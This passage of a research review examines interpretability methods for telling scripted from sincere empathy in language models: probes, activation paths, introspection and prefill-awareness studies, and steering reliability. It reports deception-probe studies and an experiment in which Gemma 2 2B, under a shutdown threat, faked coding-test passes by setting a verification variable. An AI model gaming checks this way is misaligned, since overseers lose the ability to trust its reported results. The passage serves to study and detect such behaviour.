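Within short sequences of actions, curvature helped separate successful attempts from failed ones in the airline task but helped little in the shop task. Differences in actions may explain some of the airline result, since successful attempts handed the customer to a human far more often than failed ones.

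Liang and colleagues interpret negative cosines as a tendency for each update to reverse the last. But by the calculation above, unrelated activations would give an average cosine of −0.5. They intervened at thresholds between −0.10 and −0.20, so the paths they flagged could still have been straighter than a sequence of unrelated points.

Path length also increases with every turn, whatever the model is doing, and failed attempts tended to take more turns. Liang and colleagues therefore took one reading per turn and compared readings from the same turn numbers. A comparison between caring replies would need a similar precaution, because a wordier reply would have a longer path whether or not it was sincere.

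The researchers also used curvature to decide when a model should reason at length before acting. This raised the success rate from 24.1% to 39.4%, averaged over the two customer tasks and two models. But the rule also made the model reason on the first two turns, and doing only that gave 34.9%. In the shop task with the smaller model, a rule based on which action the model was likely to take next reached 39.3%, against 39.7% for curvature, so most of the gain in that setting did not require measuring a path.

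### What a path adds to a static probe

The obvious test of a path measure is to compare it with a static probe, which reads activations without using their order, on the same examples. None of these studies reports that comparison, so their accuracy figures show that the readings contain useful information, but not that following the path extracts it better than a static probe would.

On some data, a static probe works so well that a path measure would have almost no room to improve on it. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a linear probe that read only the last token of the reply at one layer distinguished honest from deceptive replies in Gemma 3 1B with an AUROC of 0.999, far better than a classifier that used only the text. The replies were different from those in the study by Yang and colleagues, so the figures can't be compared directly.

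A single layer can also be used with matched replies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a probe on the same factual statement placed after an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The probe classifies which prompt came first without using the last five tokens, so it can't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. This setup is close to the comparison between honest answers and failed lies, and would be a natural baseline for it.

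A probe can read several layers without modelling how the activation changes from one layer to the next. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers. Yang and colleagues' classifier uses all the layers together, but it is also a weighted sum, so its 90% accuracy doesn't depend on their order. Retraining it with the layers rearranged in the same way for every answer would give the same accuracy.

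A path measure could in principle separate replies that a linear probe cannot. Suppose steady replies score 2, 2, 2, 2, while wavering replies score 3, 1, 3, 1 or 1, 3, 1, 3 equally often. Both kinds average 2 at every position, so a linear probe trained in the usual way on all four scores would do no better than a constant guess. The total change between consecutive scores separates them perfectly, since it is 0 for steady replies and 6 for wavering ones. A nonlinear probe could also learn the distinction from the four scores, because the total change is calculated from them.

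## How to test whether a signal tracks how a response was produced

A signal that separates scripted replies from uninstructed ones may only reflect the script's words, whether the signal is one score, several directions or a whole path. An experiment on empathy would have to rule this out before anyone could say the signal measures how the model produced the reply.

### A matched-pair experiment

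The experiment starts with one caring reply to the user whose father has died. The researcher feeds it through the model twice as forced text, once after the user's message alone and once with the caring script added as a system prompt. The reply is identical both times, so its wording can't explain any difference in the activations.

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations on the reply's tokens without and with the script, and let $w$ be the empathy direction, scaled to length 1. The researcher keeps the pair if

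$$|w\cdot h_1-w\cdot h_0|\le\delta$$

The researcher should fix the margin $\delta$ in advance, perhaps at a tenth of the standard deviation of empathy scores across ordinary caring replies. After collecting several hundred such pairs from many user messages and scripts, the researcher trains a linear probe, which I'll call the script probe, to tell $h_1$ from $h_0$.

A small margin doesn't guarantee a fair match. If the score with the script were 0.01 higher in every pair, every pair would meet the margin, but comparing the two empathy scores would still identify the scripted reading every time. The scripted reading should therefore have the higher score in only about half of the remaining pairs. Alternatively, the researcher can remove the empathy direction from every activation, as Malik and ElSherief did with their probes' directions, so that all the scores are exactly zero. This also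 keeps the pairs that matching would discard, which may be the ones where the script had the largest effect.

The script probe would probably succeed on these pairs, since attention can carry information from the script to every later token. What its success means depends on how it responds to other contexts:

| Text before the user's message | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A caring script in new wording | The probe recognises phrases from the training scripts |
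| An article about bereavement | The probe detects the topic |
| A script for handling refunds | The probe detects any instruction about how to behave |
| Neutral text as long as the caring script | The probe detects a longer context |
| The caring script, marked as applying only to refund requests | The probe detects caring instructions whether or not they apply |

A good script probe would classify the first context as scripted and the other four as unscripted. The last is the hardest to classify because it contains almost the same words as the real script. If the probe gives it a high score, the result is ambiguous, since the model might follow the script even where it doesn't apply.

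To find out whether the script affected the reply, the researcher can compare the reply's probability with and without it. For a reply $r$ of $n$ tokens to a message $u$, the average difference per token is

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(r_t\mid \text{script},u,r_{<t})-\log p(r_t\mid u,r_{<t})\right]$$

If $D$ is near zero, the model was about as likely to write the reply without the script as with it. If $D$ is large, the reply depended on the script. $D$ is a better label than whether a script was present, because a script may not have changed the reply.

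Testing on new scripts is essential. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 write-up of an experiment on the small model Gemma 2 2B, describes probes that used activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would cheat on a coding task. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90, but the training and test examples came from the same 17 conditions, which had different rates of cheating. When the probes were tested on a condition left out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance. The probes had mostly learned to recognise the conditions. A script probe could look accurate for the same reason if replies to the same few scripts appeared in both training and testing.

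### Replies the model would not have written

The model might almost never write the forced reply on its own in one of the two contexts. For example, if $D$ is 0.4 for a 60-token reply, the reply is $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, times less likely without the script than with it.

Models process other models' text differently from their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading the other models' replies to the same 20 prompts. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

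Their experiment with personas is closer to the case of a caring script. Llama 3.1 70B wrote replies under eight system prompts, each describing a different persona, and then read the replies under all eight prompts. Its entropy was lowest when it read a reply under the prompt that had produced it. A reply written under a caring script would plausibly also look less familiar to the model when the script is removed.

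If all the replies come from the scripted context, every scripted reading will involve the model's own text and every unscripted reading will involve inserted text. The script probe could then get a perfect result by detecting unfamiliar text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the directions along which Llama represented surprise and entropy changed almost completely when they replaced its turns in a conversation with another model's, so the probe may have a large difference to detect.

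The researcher can remove this confound by taking half the replies from each context and reading all of them in both:

| | Read without the script | Read with the script |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the script | own text | inserted text |
| Written with the script | inserted text | own text |

Own and inserted text now appear equally often with and without the script, so familiarity alone no longer gives away the label.

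Half the readings still involve text that the model didn't write in that context. The researcher should therefore also sample perhaps 200 natural replies in each context and pair those closest in meaning, length and empathy score across contexts. Close pairs shouldn't be hard to find, given how similar the models' caring replies were in the study by Kumar and colleagues. The paired replies will still differ slightly in wording, so the script probe has to beat a classifier given only the text. If a probe trained on forced text also passes this test, unfamiliar text and small differences in wording can't easily explain its success.

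### Whether models can tell their own words from inserted ones

If a model can recognise inserted text, it must have some information about where its words came from.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he had also added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

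Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Adding the vector for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right vector only after the inserted answer. The model therefore seems to check its answer against something it had represented beforehand. This may be the closest experiment in this literature to a test of how a response arose, because the visible text stayed the same and only the earlier activations differed.

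Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to "think of a food", inserted the opening words "Haggis is", and then had it report whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. Across five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the attention keys and values of the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

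The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model must have made the comparison when it had to give a verdict, using information stored at the user's message. A trait score averaged over the reply could miss this information. In the empathy experiment, the researcher should also record activations on a follow-up question such as "Why did you put it that way?"

A random word or an unexpected food is much easier to notice than a caring reply from a slightly different context. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted longer passages that argued against a model's usual preference, such as a case for blockbuster games when it normally chose indie games. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these passages, depending on where they were inserted, and never flagged its own text. In one setting,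 more explicit prompting raised detection to 95%.

Models also often reacted to inserted text without identifying it, returning to their usual preference while still claiming the text as their own. Detection depended mainly on the text's style, while the return depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Wang and colleagues found that their software had left hidden formatting tags in some inserted messages, and that removing the tags changed how often models disowned the text. A forced caring reply should therefore match the model's usual style and formatting exactly, or the script probe may learn these differences instead.

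### Asking the model directly

Even if a model can sometimes recognise its own words, experiments on injected concepts suggest that its own account of whether its sympathy came from the script would be unreliable. In these experiments, a researcher adds a vector for a concept to the model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

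In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B detected an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. The models could apparently detect that something was unusual without identifying it. At many layers, they also answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection, so only the layers without this bias provide good evidence.

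Prompting also affects the results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model identified injections in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms, when its prompt included a document explaining how it might access its earlier states.

Smaller models did much worse in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters had to say whether someone had altered their computation, and their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is about chance. A linear probe on the same activations detected the change with an accuracy of 95.8% in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report. A scripted reply is also less unusual than an injected vector, because chat models normally follow instructions. The script probe therefore seems more promising than the model's own account.

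### Checking that the probe has found something real

A flexible probe can fit labels unrelated to the activations' meaning. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. They called a probe "selective" if it did well on the real task and badly on the random one. A selective probe's success was more likely to come from the representation than from memorising words.

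Researchers now combine several controls, and Ferrara uses an unusually full set. Most of them would be useful in the empathy experiment:

- **Shuffled labels.** Ferrara retrained the probe 200 times with randomly shuffled labels, and it never reached its real accuracy.
- **Sham runs.** The model answers the same questions when nothing has changed, which shows how often it reports a change anyway. For the script probe, the equivalent is a pair of unscripted contexts that differ only in something trivial, such as the date.
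- **A text-only observer.** Another model sees only the visible output. The script probe has to do better than this observer on replies that aren't identical.
- **A known positive.** Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report the changes, and it did so almost perfectly. This showed that the method could detect the ability in a model that had it.
- **Matched random changes.** A random change that disrupts the output equally shows whether the model is noticing a particular change or just damage. Ferrara achieved a proper match in only one of the eight models.

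When shuffling the labels, the researcher should swap them for a whole script at a time, because replies under the same script resemble each other. With five scripts, there are only 32 ways to do this, and they form pairs with opposite labels that give the same accuracy. Even a perfect probe would then have a p-value of at least 1 in 16, or about 6%. With eight scripts, the minimum is 1 in 128.

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

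A script probe that passed all these checks would still only predict which context a reply came from. The model might not use the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers usually steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether its replies change.

Successful steering doesn't show that the direction is the right one to use as a score. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this under certain assumptions. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activation on prompt $x$ affects the model's scores for every possible next token. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes those scores by about $\alpha J(x)v$. If another vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J(x)v_0=0$, then

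$$J(x)(v+v_0)=J(x)v$$

The vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ therefore steer the model identically, and there are infinitely many such alternatives.

Suppose that only the first of two coordinates affects the output. Adding the vector $(1,0)$ then has the same effect as adding $(1,5)$. Without rescaling, the first vector gives replies at $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ scores of 2 and 0, while the second gives them 2 and 5. Two vectors that are equally good for steering can thus rank the same replies in opposite orders. Steering still provides some information, because both vectors share the component that affects the output, but it can't be used to determine which replies should get the same score.

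The proof assumes that the network is smooth, that steering is weak enough for the linear approximation to hold, and that directions with no effect exist. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if the same $v_0$ has no effect on any prompt, which is a stronger condition than each prompt having some direction with no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, changed the text. They did not measure the directions with no effect from $J$ itself.

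They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values under 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B. This supports the claim that many directions have little effect, although a vector of length 1 could be small compared with the steering vector.

Some traits fit this result less well. With 50 random directions per trait, the effects for sentiment and politeness reached about 0.24 to 0.29. In another test, the effects for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger values to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation and so should usually make the effect size, d, smaller. Of the traits they tested, politeness and agreeableness are closest to empathy, so I wouldn't assume that the result fully applies to empathy.

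### When steering is unreliable

Steering can also work inconsistently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering tended to be more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in a direction closer to that of their average, and when that average direction better separated the positive and negative training examples.

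When an empathy vector is an average of activation differences, measuring how well those differences agree could be a check that takes little compute. If sincere replies move the activations by $(1,0)$ and performed replies move them by $(0,1)$, each difference has a cosine of 0.71 with the average. The cosine would be 1 if both kinds of reply moved the activations in the same direction. Low agreement would be a reason to suspect that the vector mixes different things, though varied topics could also lower agreement. High agreement wouldn't show that the replies were all sincere, since they could all have followed the same kind of instruction.

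The thesis also compared vectors made with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, as one would expect if many directions have similar effects. The thesis concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

### Removing a direction that predicts cheating

In the cheating experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a direction predicted a behaviour, but removing it had little effect. The model had failed a coding task seven times and faced a threat of shutdown. It could try again honestly or fake a pass, for example by setting a variable that marked the solution as verified.

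The experimenter trained a probe on the activations of the model's responses to predict cheating, then subtracted the probe's direction from every token at layer 20 while the model wrote new responses. (These are different from the probes on the prompt that failed in new conditions.) Two language models judged how often it cheated before and after the change:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
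|---|---|---|
| Faking a variable, no emotion steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| Faking a variable, steered towards calm and confident | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Copying a stored answer, steered towards calm and confident | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

On average, the cheating rate didn't change according to Sonnet and fell by 9 points according to Opus, with nearly all of the fall coming from one condition. Removing a second direction, for engagement with the task, didn't consistently reduce cheating either. But the model did respond to some interventions. In one test, adding or subtracting a direction derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions moved the cheating rate between 20% and 72%.

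This is weak evidence. Each condition had only 30 to 50 responses, so a real effect of 20 points in one condition could easily have gone unnoticed. The judges also disagreed, with one finding cheating in 80% of a set of responses and the other in 33%. LessWrong automatically rejected the post, citing its rule against work written or edited by a language model, and nobody appears to have replicated the result.

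Even if the result holds up, it has ordinary explanations. The probe's signal peaked about halfway through cheating responses, so it may have detected the text of the cheating rather than the decision to cheat. Removing a trained probe's direction usually leaves part of the difference between the two groups, as it did in Malik and ElSherief's persona experiments. Training a model against a score can also change the score without changing the behaviour.

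For empathy, a swap would be more informative than removal. Let $q$ be the script probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The researcher gives the scripted run the value along $q$ that the unscripted run had, and leaves everything else alone:

$$h_1'=h_1+\big((h_0-h_1)\cdot q\big)\,q$$

If the model then behaves more like it does without the script, and a random swap with an equally large effect on the output doesn't cause the same shift, the direction probably matters. But this test needs a behaviour that differs between the two contexts, so it can't use the caring reply, which is the same in both.

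### What the model does next

The difference may only appear after the reply. A researcher could continue the conversation in ways that the script doesn't cover:

- **Care becomes costly.** The assistant also has to complete an insurance form, and the user becomes too upset to answer. The researcher records whether it puts the form aside.
- **The script ends.** A later instruction says that the script no longer applies. The researcher records whether the assistant still pays attention to her grief when she asks about returning to work.
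- **The script gets in the way.** The script calls for a gentle question, but the user asks for no more questions. A model that follows the script mechanically might ask one anyway.

Each test needs a comparison with the unscripted context. For instance, when the researcher ends the script in one conversation, they should withdraw an irrelevant instruction in the unscripted one, because withdrawing any instruction might make the model more businesslike. Tests that challenge a model's beliefs use similar follow-ups, but they require a claim that can be true or false.

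A current chat model may well stay caring in both contexts, because its developers trained it to be caring. That would be a reason to doubt that the script changed its behaviour much, but it wouldn't be evidence that the script probe had failed. The tests would be more informative on a model whose care varies when it has no script.

The strongest test of the script probe would use only scripted conversations. If the probe's score on the first reply predicted whether care continued after the script ended, it couldn't do so just by detecting a script, because every conversation would have one. The messages or replies would have to vary, because identical inputs give identical activations. Those differences in the text could themselves predict later care, so the researcher would need to show that the score predicts it better than the visible conversation does. A score that passed this test would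 be measuring a disposition to keep caring for the user.

### How many pairs are enough

A perfect result on a small test says less than it seems to. Suppose that the script probe classifies 30 independent pairs correctly out of 30. If its true error rate is $e$, the probability of this happening is $(1-e)^{30}$. The largest error rate that still gives a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

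$$e=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx0.095$$

So the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is nearly 10%. With 15 pairs, the size of the test set for Cadile's empathy probe, the bound is 18% even if all are correct. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 pairs with no errors.

Detecting a weaker signal also takes a larger sample. A researcher needs about 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that a probe with a true accuracy of 60% beats guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the behavioural tests, if care continues in 70% of conversations in one context and 60% in another, detecting the difference would take about 280 conversations in each context.

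These numbers assume that the examples are independent. Thirty pairs that share three scripts can show that a probe works on those scripts, but they provide little more evidence than three examples would about how well it will work on a new script.
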